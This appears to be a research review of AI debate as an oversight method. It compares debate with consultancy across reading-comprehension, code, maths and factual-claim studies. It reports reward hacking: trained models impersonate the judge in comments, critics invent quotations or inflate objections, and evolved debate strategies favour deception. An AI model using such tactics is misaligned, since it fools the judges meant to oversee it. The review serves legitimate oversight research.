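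The exclusion cannot remove any memory of the stories or their published answers that the models had before tuning. The remaining questions also share features with the excluded ones, such as how QuALITY's writers phrase correct answers and tempting wrong ones. A judge tuned on hundreds of these pairs could learn these patterns without having seen any of the test stories.

The judge had also learned from the same kind of debate that the debaters had learned to imitate, and such familiarity can affect scores. Arnesen and colleagues suspected that the judge was sceptical of the first Llama consultant partly because it had learned from consultancies by people and GPT-4-Turbo. A judge might do worse with an unfamiliar style of argument or type of question.

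Arnesen and colleagues did not report a no-story baseline for the tuned judge, so the gain from debate is unknown. The average gain is 29 points if the tuned judge would have scored 48% without the story, as Khan and colleagues' judge did, and 10 points if it would have scored 67%, as Radhakrishnan's blind judge did. Training did not improve Radhakrishnan's blind judge, which is some reason to think that tuning adds little to a model's ability to guess answers without the story.

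The four-point rise is more reliable than any estimate of the total gain, because the same judge answered the same questions throughout and could infer just as much from their wording at every stage. However, the judge could remember some stories only after seeing a quotation, and the trained debaters gave it more chances to do so by quoting almost twice as much.

### A second judge, but no second dataset

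Arnesen and colleagues checked whether the debaters had merely learned to exploit the judge used in training. They had an untuned GPT-4o judge the same models and compared the win rates. The two judges' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so some of what the consultants had learned seems to have worked mainly on the training judge.

This is good evidence that the debaters' persuasiveness did not depend on the judge's tuning. It is weaker evidence about which answers are correct, because two judges can find the same debater more persuasive and both be wrong. GPT-4o also comes from the same developer as GPT-4-Turbo and may have been trained on the same stories.

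Arnesen and colleagues tested their debaters only on QuALITY and acknowledged that this limits their conclusions to one domain. Michael said in his talk that the result also fell short of the purpose of debate, because the judge had become more accurate but nobody had yet used its verdicts to train a model to give more accurate answers.

It would take fairly little work to test the trained debaters on another kind of hidden document, with both the tuned judge and an untuned one. If accuracy still rose with training, the debaters would have learned something more general than how to argue about QuALITY's stories.

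### Evolving strategies instead of training models

Reedi and colleagues (October 2025) improved the debaters' instructions without changing the models. They began with 35 short strategies in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Some were sensible, such as using logical deduction, while others just read "You lie" or "You're god". The strategies competed in debates about QuALITY stories. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest. In one family, they kept the worst strategies instead, as a control. They repeated this process for 20 generations.

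The researchers compared two ways of selecting debate strategies. Persuasion kept strategies that won debates, whether or not their answers were correct, while truth kept pairs of strategies that helped the judge find the correct answer. The researchers used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, evolving the strategies on 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions and testing them on the same number of new ones.

"Generalization" here means that a strategy does about as well on new QuALITY questions as on those used to evolve it. The generalization gap is accuracy on the old questions minus accuracy on the new ones. The table shows the gap for persuasion minus the gap for truth, in percentage points, so a negative number means that persuasion generalized better.

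| Questions in each set | 7B model | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −13.9 | −1.8 | −9.7 |
| 5 | −7.4 | −1.9 | +3.7 |
| 10 | −5.8 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| 100 | −0.6 | +1.6 | −3.2 |

Persuasion had the lower gap in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but the headline figure of 13.94 points comes from a test with three questions in each set. The confidence intervals come from resampling the 15 best strategies, not the questions, so they do not measure how much the result would change with different questions. With 100 questions, the differences are small, and persuasion has the lower gap in only some comparisons.

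Selecting for persuasion also gives a lower gap partly because of how the comparison is set up. Selecting for truth uses the correct answers to the old questions, so it can favour strategies that happen to suit those answers. Selecting for persuasion never uses them, so it has less opportunity to overfit. A low gap also does not require high accuracy, since a strategy that does equally badly on both sets of questions has a gap of zero. However, Reedi and colleagues report that persuasion often matched or beat truth on the new questions, which is more relevant to whether it produces better debates.

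Their version of the task differs enough from the earlier ones that the results are hard to compare. For the wrong option, they used the answer listed after the correct one in the dataset instead of the best distractor. Many of these wrong answers are probably easier to dismiss without the story. Their published instructions for the debater and the judge do not mention verified quotes, so a debater could invent evidence with little risk of exposure. In one run with the 7B model, deception overtook rationality as the highest-rated family in the last two generations. The researchers advise against selecting for persuasion alone because it can reward deceptive strategies.

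The researchers ran all their tests on QuALITY, a limitation they attribute to computing costs. The study compares ways of choosing debate strategies for one collection of stories, so its evidence of generalization does not cover other kinds of question.

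## Debate on code, logic and mathematics

In programming, logic and mathematics, researchers can give the judge everything the debaters have and still check its verdict against a test program or a known solution. In the 2024 study of nine datasets, debate gave judges little or no advantage over direct answering on tasks without a hidden text. Several teams tried such tasks again in 2026, with newer models and a different form of debate.

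These tasks remove most of the suspected artifacts. The judge reads the whole problem, so it does not rely on the debaters for verified excerpts from a hidden text. One debater writes its own solution, so there are no answer options to give clues. The test also remains valid if the judge can find the answer unaided, since working through a problem is a legitimate way to check someone else's solution. But the models' training data may include the problems and their solutions, just as it may include QuALITY's stories.

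### A proposer and a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal gave the debaters different roles. A proposer solves the problem, and a critic reads the solution and decides whether it agrees, so neither has to defend an answer it believes is wrong. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same developer judges whether the solution is correct.

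The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and produce the exact output grid.

Two simpler conditions using the same solutions served as comparisons for debate. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. In answer-only judging, the nearest equivalent to QuALITY's no-story baseline, the judge sees just the problem and the solution.

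The proposers were right on roughly 60% to 74% of the problems, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. The researchers therefore measured macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each kind of solution, correct and incorrect, they calculated

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and averaged the two results. A judge that accepted every solution from a proposer that is right 60.8% of the time would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because it would never identify an incorrect solution.

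The table combines the May results with the separate scores for each condition that *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported in June. One point is 0.01 of macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy (95% interval) | Debate's lead over answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) | 17.2 points |
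| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 points (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.7 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 points (6.2 to 25.8) | 15.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 points (−0.9 to 3.7) | 0.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 points (−3.4 to 3.1) | 1.0 point |

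Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those three, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy. Accepting an incorrect solution is the error that matters most when verdicts are used as a training signal.

Opus 4.5 was an exception in one respect. It rejected many correct solutions when it judged without the critic's opinion. Seeing that opinion raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33 points and of incorrect ones by 8.5 points.

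Rebuttals again made almost no difference to verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

### When the critic is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

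In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic's macro-F1 was about the same as a judge's when the judge saw only the solution. The critics were still better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage did not predict whether debate would help. The judges in these pairings also checked less when a critic was present. In a review of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. Judges in the successful pairings checked in at least 78% of cases in every condition.

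The condition on the critic follows partly from arithmetic. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. A judge that adopts the critic's verdicts improves only if the critic's score is higher than the judge's earlier score.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledged in June that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" to a large extent. For Qwen3.5-35B on code, recall (the share of cases of a given kind that the judge identifies) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop may occur because the problems the critic gets wrong are harder. Even so, the drop is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking reported in May. A judge may write out a check and then defer to the critic anyway.

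Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the results also cannot show whether one would be enough alone. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a well-supported hypothesis. It still suggests that, before anyone relies on debate, it would be useful to measure whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge and whether the judge's verdicts improve when it sees the critic's opinion.

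### A weak baseline makes debate look better

The Qwen result on code depends heavily on how well the judge does without a critic. The researchers originally instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check. When they removed these instructions or used a stronger judge, the scores without a critic rose but the debate scores hardly changed.

| Judge and instructions | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
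|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

The researchers regard 7.3 points as the fairer estimate for the smaller judge. On QuALITY, too, the size of the gain depended heavily on the judge's score without debate. However, simpler instructions lowered every score for gpt-oss-20B, partly because it produced more verdicts that the software could not read.

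One commenter on the researchers' post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because a judge that accepts most solutions can score lower than one that guesses evenly, even if neither can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Elasky and colleagues calculated that different acceptance rates could explain only about one point of debate's lead with Qwen on code. They also published debate's leads in plain accuracy, which were 7.6 points for that pairing, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus. The accuracy leads are the ones to compare with debate's leads over consultancy on QuALITY, although the consultants on QuALITY had to defend wrong answers half the time.

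The June results also cover mathematics, with between 721 and 745 competition problems per pairing.

| Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy | Debate's lead over answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 15.5 points | 4.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 6.4 points | −0.4 points |
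| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 3.4 points | −5.0 points |

Debate beat consultancy in every row, but only one judge did better with debate than with the solution alone. Consultancy made all three judges worse because the consultant persuaded them to accept wrong solutions, so most of debate's lead came from avoiding that harm. The 15.5-point lead in the first row was only 2.5 points in plain accuracy.

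The researchers also tested whether a second consultant would do as well as a critic on code. Two consultants each solved the problem and defended their own solutions. Adding the second consultant made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points. A second consultant had helped more on QuALITY, where the two defended opposite answers. On code, the second consultant had no reason to point out a flaw in the first one's solution.

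### When the answer key is wrong

Automatic tests can contain errors. In an earlier experiment by the same team on BigCodeBench, a popular programming benchmark, judges accepted 90% of supposedly incorrect solutions after debate, compared with 30% in answer-only judging. The researchers attributed this to faults in the benchmark. One task asks for a series covering a range of dates with both ends included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test is written for nine. Both debaters wrote solutions with ten entries, and the judge's decision to accept them was scored as wrong.

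An automated review that drew on the debate transcripts flagged faults in 646 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks. Elasky and colleagues argue that such faults distort debate more than the other conditions because they give a critic something to exploit. In the BigCodeBench experiment, a judge that had become better at recognising sound code could have appeared to get worse.

The team dropped several datasets because their answers were unreliable, and others because the models already solved nearly every problem. These are good reasons, but as with Khan and colleagues' choice of QuALITY, the results come from the datasets left after unsuitable ones were ruled out. Debate had done badly on BigCodeBench, one of the dropped datasets.

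### Training a model to satisfy a judge

All of these experiments measured verdicts about finished solutions. But debate is meant to train models, and a judge that is accurate at the start of training may not stay accurate. A model rewarded for a judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small model against a judge that had no answer key. The share of the model's school mathematics answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

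*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton et al., 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. The study trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. The same model learned to solve problems as "Alice" and to criticise the solutions as "Bob". The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25, so Bob always gained from a rejection, even of a correct solution.

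The researchers compared this with training Alice against the judge without Bob, and with rewarding Alice directly for correct answers. They measured accuracy on problems held back from training.

| Training method | Highest accuracy reached |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate scored 74.7, recovering 45% of the gap between training against the judge alone (72.6) and training on correct answers (77.3). This is different from the gap between a judge's two baselines.

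The 2.1-point improvement is small and uncertain. The researchers put the probability that debate was better at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also had only three training runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with correct answers.

The researchers attach more importance to what happened after the peak. Without Bob, accuracy fell as training continued, while the judge's approval kept rising. With Bob, accuracy levelled off near its peak. On tasks with no known answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is valuable even if that peak is hardly higher than it would be without the method.

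Without Bob, Alice learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and the transcripts show that these comments fooled the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Alice learned more slowly in debate training, which could delay reward hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers made each update to the model a quarter as large, and only half of each batch trained Alice. Training without a critic at the same slower rate would show how much of debate's benefit comes from slower learning.

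### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments with no limit on critique length, he won almost every debate by writing more, and Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. They then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even so, Bob complained about trivial ambiguities and announced catastrophic flaws in capital letters. Instructions made little lasting difference, as Bob learned the same behaviour whether the researchers told him to confirm correct solutions or to attack.

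Kenton and colleagues are not very worried that Bob, the critic, may be dishonest, because after training they would use only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues for a client regardless of guilt. But they worry that a short word limit could stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. The judge was easily swayed, even though it had the solution and could have checked them. Giving Alice a rebuttal made this judge more reliable, although rebuttals had not helped the standard judge. Quote-checking software could therefore be useful even when nothing is hidden from the judge.

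Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau ran a similar experiment in 2026, also in mathematics and with a weaker judge. They too compared debate with training without a critic and with training on correct answers. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, because the starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had nearly mastered both solving and judging them. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

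Solutions could improve while verdicts got worse because the judge's signal only has to be informative on average, as Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, points out. Suppose that half of a model's solutions are correct, and that a judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones. The judge's accuracy is 75%. If harsh critiques lower these rates to 30% and 5%, its accuracy falls to 62.5%, but correct solutions are still rewarded more often than incorrect ones, so training still favors correct solutions.

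Arcadia's own experiments suggest that the critic may not need training. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It imitated training the proposer by selecting the solutions that did best with the judge, and training the critic by selecting the most damaging critiques. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them less accurate, and adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference. Rebuttals helped on programming problems and grid puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

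Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn alongside Alice were no better than no critic. Different methods could explain the disagreement, since real training can produce tricks that would almost never appear among 50 samples. Arcadia's main tests also used only 28 problems, and the group says it could not have detected a small benefit.

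Kenton and colleagues' work also supports the idea that a better critic is not enough unless the judge can use its criticism. In a separate test, they trained Bob with the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

### Are these replications of the QuALITY result?

| | Khan and colleagues on QuALITY | Elasky and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 |
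|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters' advantage | They can read the story | They are more capable than the judge | They become more capable than the judge during training |
| Roles | Each defends an assigned answer | One solves, the other agrees or disagrees | One solves, the other gains from a rejection |
| Main comparison | No help, or a consultant who is wrong half the time | A consultant defending its own solution | Training without a critic |
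| Measure | Judge's accuracy | Judge's macro-F1 | Accuracy of the trained model |
| Result for debate | 28 points above no help | 14 to 16 points above consultancy in three of five pairings | 2.1 points higher at its peak |

The 2024 study repeated the QuALITY experiment on new material, but none of the 2026 studies did. They changed both the protocol and the models, so their successes do not overturn the earlier weak results from debates without a hidden text.

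They do support the broader idea that an independent model can help a judge by pointing out errors. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also thought Elasky and colleagues' version was closer to a "scaffolded grader" than debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer, and the researchers accepted that it was not adversarial. Kenton and colleagues' version is adversarial, but its main result concerns what a model learns during training, which most of the QuALITY experiments did not examine.

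### Have the models seen these problems before?

CodeContests+ draws on Codeforces and other public programming contests, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are public too. No one seems to have published a test of how many of these problems the models remember. On ARC-AGI-2, the judges Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 solved only 12.5% and 29% of the puzzles alone, so they had clearly not memorised most of the answers. The debaters solved over 60%, which could reflect greater ability, better memory or both.

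The debaters' memory matters more here than on QuALITY. Suppose that the critic and the judge can each classify 75% of unfamiliar solutions correctly, but the critic also remembers the answers to a fifth of the problems. Its accuracy is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%

If the judge adopts the critic's verdicts, it gains five points, even though the critic is no better at finding errors in new work. Larger models tend to memorize more, so contamination alone could create the advantage over the judge that Elasky and colleagues found necessary. Answer-only judging would not reveal the critic's memorization, because it measures only what the judge knows.

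Memorised answers are less of a concern in the training comparisons. Kenton and colleagues used a private collection of problems, which lowers the risk, although the same company may have used those problems before. More importantly, they started every method from the same model, so anything it already remembered was available with and without a critic. Arcadia selected problems that Sonnet solved in between 5% and 60% of attempts, which should exclude most of those whose answers Sonnet had memorised.

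Programming contests offer a simple way to check for contamination, because organisers keep publishing new problems. Researchers could compare debate's benefit on problems of similar difficulty published before and after the models' training ended. If the critic's advantage over the judge shrank on the newer problems, memorisation of the older ones would be a likely cause.

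## Debate on factual claims that judges hold beliefs about

Michael et al. and Khan et al. used fiction from QuALITY so that judges would have no relevant knowledge, but this also meant the judges had few opinions to change. In Khan et al.'s study, mistaken intuitions or prior beliefs contributed to only 5% of the wrong debate verdicts. Experiments on QuALITY therefore can't show whether debate can correct a judge's false belief.

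People who supervise AI systems will often have opinions about the subject, some of them wrong. Two teams have tested debate on real-world factual claims with judges who gave their own answers before the debate.

### Asking judges before the debate

A baseline measured separately from the debates can involve different people or even different questions, as it did for Khan and colleagues' human judges. Having each judge answer the same question before and after the debate removes those differences.

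Researchers can then also count corrections and reversals separately. Suppose 50 of 100 judges are right before a debate and 60 are right afterwards. The debate may have corrected 10 wrong answers and reversed no correct ones, or it may have corrected 30 and reversed 20. A separate baseline would show a ten-point gain in both cases, but the second kind of debate would be risky for judges who already know the subject well.

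Human judges who are asked for an answer before the debate may stick to it because they have already given it, or improve on it simply by thinking again. Neither team included a group that answered twice with nothing in between. Asking first also misses any knowledge that a model judge retrieves only during the debate.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that a model judge's prior beliefs played a significant role in its verdicts on subjective questions. They suggested measuring these beliefs to see whether debate reduces their influence.

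### COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges based on their views on COVID-19. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

The judges had to decide whether claims were true or false, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones, or that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. The researchers selected 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. They used GPT-4o to screen out unsuitable claims, including any whose wording gave away the answer, then reviewed the rest by hand.

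Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, took part in three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

For each claim, the debaters received a collection of web sources, some accurate and some containing misinformation, but the judges still saw only what the debaters chose to cite. GPT-4o had expanded the search results to provide enough material, so it wrote some of the "source" text itself. Rahman and colleagues do not describe any software that checked the debaters' citations against the sources.

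| Judges' views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped judges with mainstream views most, but they are comparing it with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy and raised that of sceptical judges. This difference between the groups is uncertain, since a test of whether they responded differently to the two protocols gave p = 0.13.

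The judges' general views were also only weakly related to their initial accuracy on the specific claims. Sceptics started just two to four points below mainstream judges. The seven-point gain among sceptics is therefore not evidence that debate overcame their scepticism.

The order of the sessions may have inflated debate's lead over consultancy. The judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then kept 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were probably more careful. They may also have been better at weighing arguments, though they did not know much more about the claims, since initial accuracy was only two points higher in the debate sessions.

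Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge and gave it personas based on the human judges' demographics and COVID-19 beliefs. After debate, it was 77.3% accurate with a persona, 78.5% if the debaters knew the persona, and 69.8% with no persona. The researchers see this as a promising sign for automated oversight, but the higher accuracy is odd because many of the personas included false beliefs. The personas also did not bring GPT-4o's verdicts after debate closer to those of the people it was imitating, with agreement at 66% with a persona and 68% without one. They do not seem to have reproduced people's beliefs well enough to show how debate affects them.

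### Ten technologies

Carro and colleagues followed their 2025 study of debaters' beliefs with a larger experiment that gave debaters no source text. They published it in October 2026 as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, controlled nuclear fusion and images of black holes. They chose topics that most people know little about so that judges' beliefs would be weak.

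Each topic has a true and a false general statement, and each pair of specific statements is divided the same way. For supersonic aircraft, the general question is whether anyone has built reliable ones. One specific question is about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded such flights were not viable. Someone who believes supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement.

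Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers collected 507 human decisions across five experiments. Roughly equal numbers of people began with the true and the false general belief, and each person judged one debate or consultancy.

In the main debate experiment, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people (p = .028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75% among 80 people. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

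### Correcting mistakes and keeping correct answers

Both teams' published percentages can be converted into the number of mistakes that judges corrected and the number of correct answers they gave up.

| Study | Protocol | Initial mistakes corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
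| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, debate corrected some of the judges' false beliefs, but no more often than consultancy, in which a single adviser is wrong half the time. Debate's advantage was that judges gave up far fewer correct answers.

Consultancy does well at correcting judges' mistakes because half of the consultants argue for the correct answer. In Rahman and colleagues' study, consultants arguing for the correct answer persuaded 75% of the judges who started out wrong, while those arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 51% of the judges who started out right. Adding an opponent, as debate does, makes it harder to change judges' minds in either direction, especially away from the correct answer.

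In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult a GPT-3.5 model whose own answers were correct on three out of four questions. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those participants moved less towards the model's own answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. The last finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replicating.

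### How solid is the human gain?

In Carro and colleagues' study, judges in the debate group started out ten percentage points less accurate than those in the consultancy group, so they had more mistakes to correct. Judges who held the true general belief started at about the same level in both groups (62% and 60%), but those who held the false belief were initially right 20% of the time in the debate group and 37.5% in the consultancy group. On final scores alone, the debate group led by nine points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 6 points behind to 24 ahead.

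In two of the other experiments, people judged a debate individually before discussing it with others, so their first two answers can be added to those of the main group. Accuracy rose by 16, 11 and 4 points in the three experiments. Together, these 324 people went from 48.5% to 58.6%, starting close to the level of the consultancy group. This ten-point gain is a better estimate than 16. They corrected 35% of their mistakes and changed 16% of their correct answers to wrong ones.

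The small number of topics is another weakness. The p-value of .028 assumes that the 92 judges' changes of mind were independent, but about nine people judged each topic. If people judging the same topic tended to change in the same direction, the evidence would be weaker. Carro and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.04 among model judges' verdicts on the same topic. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.04 in people's changes would raise the p-value to about .08.

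The statements also share a cue, because for all ten topics the true general statement is that the technology exists or that scientists are making progress, and the false one denies it. A judge who always chose the more advanced-sounding option would get nearly everything right. People judged only one debate each, so they could not have learned this pattern during the experiment. But the pattern also means that a debate can often succeed by establishing a single fact. In one published transcript, a debater argues that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A judge who has heard of Concorde needs only a reminder to reject this, and the opponent provides one by pointing out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976.

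Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to other statements. After a debate, 89 people answered a different question about the same topic and were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. If the benefit carries over, the shared cue could explain it, because someone who has learned that supersonic airliners existed can answer several of the other questions.

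No domain expert checked the statements, and some turn on definitions. For example, whether 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs depends largely on what counts as an organ.

### Model judges that already know the answers

The facts behind these statements were probably in the model judges' training data. Without help, people were right about half the time, while the five commercial models were right 85% to 93% of the time, which left the models much less room to improve.

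| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite significant (p = .068), and it declined slightly more in consultancy.

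Four of the five models corrected between 30% and 63% of their mistakes, similar to the human rate of 35%. The difference is less clear than the paper's title suggests, which contrasts humans, who correct their judgments, with weaker models, which do not. These four models gained less overall because they had few mistakes to correct and many correct answers to lose. There were few mistakes, and even fewer distinct questions, because each debate appears twice with the arguments in a different order. Still, only Claude Sonnet 4 clearly corrected a smaller share of its mistakes than humans did.

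Three small open models became less accurate, largely because of the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42% when it came second. People may have order preferences too, but results from a judge this sensitive to position are weak evidence about the value of debate.

Carro and colleagues gave model judges false beliefs by writing them into the judges' instructions. Among these judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. The researchers told each model to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They note that a model may have seen these instructions as conflicting. A debate might even help a model stay in character, because each debater explains which specific statement fits which general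 belief. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether debate can correct a belief that a model actually holds.

### Missing information or mistaken belief

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. Khan and colleagues' model judge gained 28 points on stories whose events it could not have known, whereas most of the model judges here already knew the facts. The suggestion also fits the weak results Shah and colleagues cited from tasks without hidden information. But Carro and colleagues did not directly vary the gap in information or ability between debaters and judges, and they call their interpretation of it tentative. The experiments they compare also differ in models and questions.

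The human results may support the same explanation. The topics were unfamiliar, and people's average confidence before the main debate was only 58 out of 100. In the debate experiments, less confident people gained about four points more than confident ones, although this difference was not significant. Many judges may have been learning that a technology exists rather than giving up a conviction. If so, the debaters still had information the judges lacked, even without a hidden story, because they could draw on everything Claude Opus 4.5 had learned in training.

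People gained from debate even though no software confirmed what the debaters said and they were told not to look anything up. Human judges therefore do not seem to need verified quotes to benefit, at least when a familiar fact can settle the question. The gain of about ten points is much smaller than the 28 points Khan and colleagues reported for people on QuALITY, but the questions and debaters were too different to say how much of the gap is due to the lack of verified quotes.

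Rahman and colleagues found that debate corrected a smaller share of judges' mistakes when the judges were more confident. It corrected 62% of mistakes made with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. Among the most confident judges, consultancy corrected 42%, though the difference from debate could be due to chance.

Researchers could separate the effect of information from that of argument by giving some judges a neutral list of the facts the debaters cited and others the full debate. Both groups would need to include judges with weak beliefs and judges with firm ones. If the list worked as well as the debate for weak beliefs but not for firm ones, argument would matter mainly for overcoming firm beliefs.
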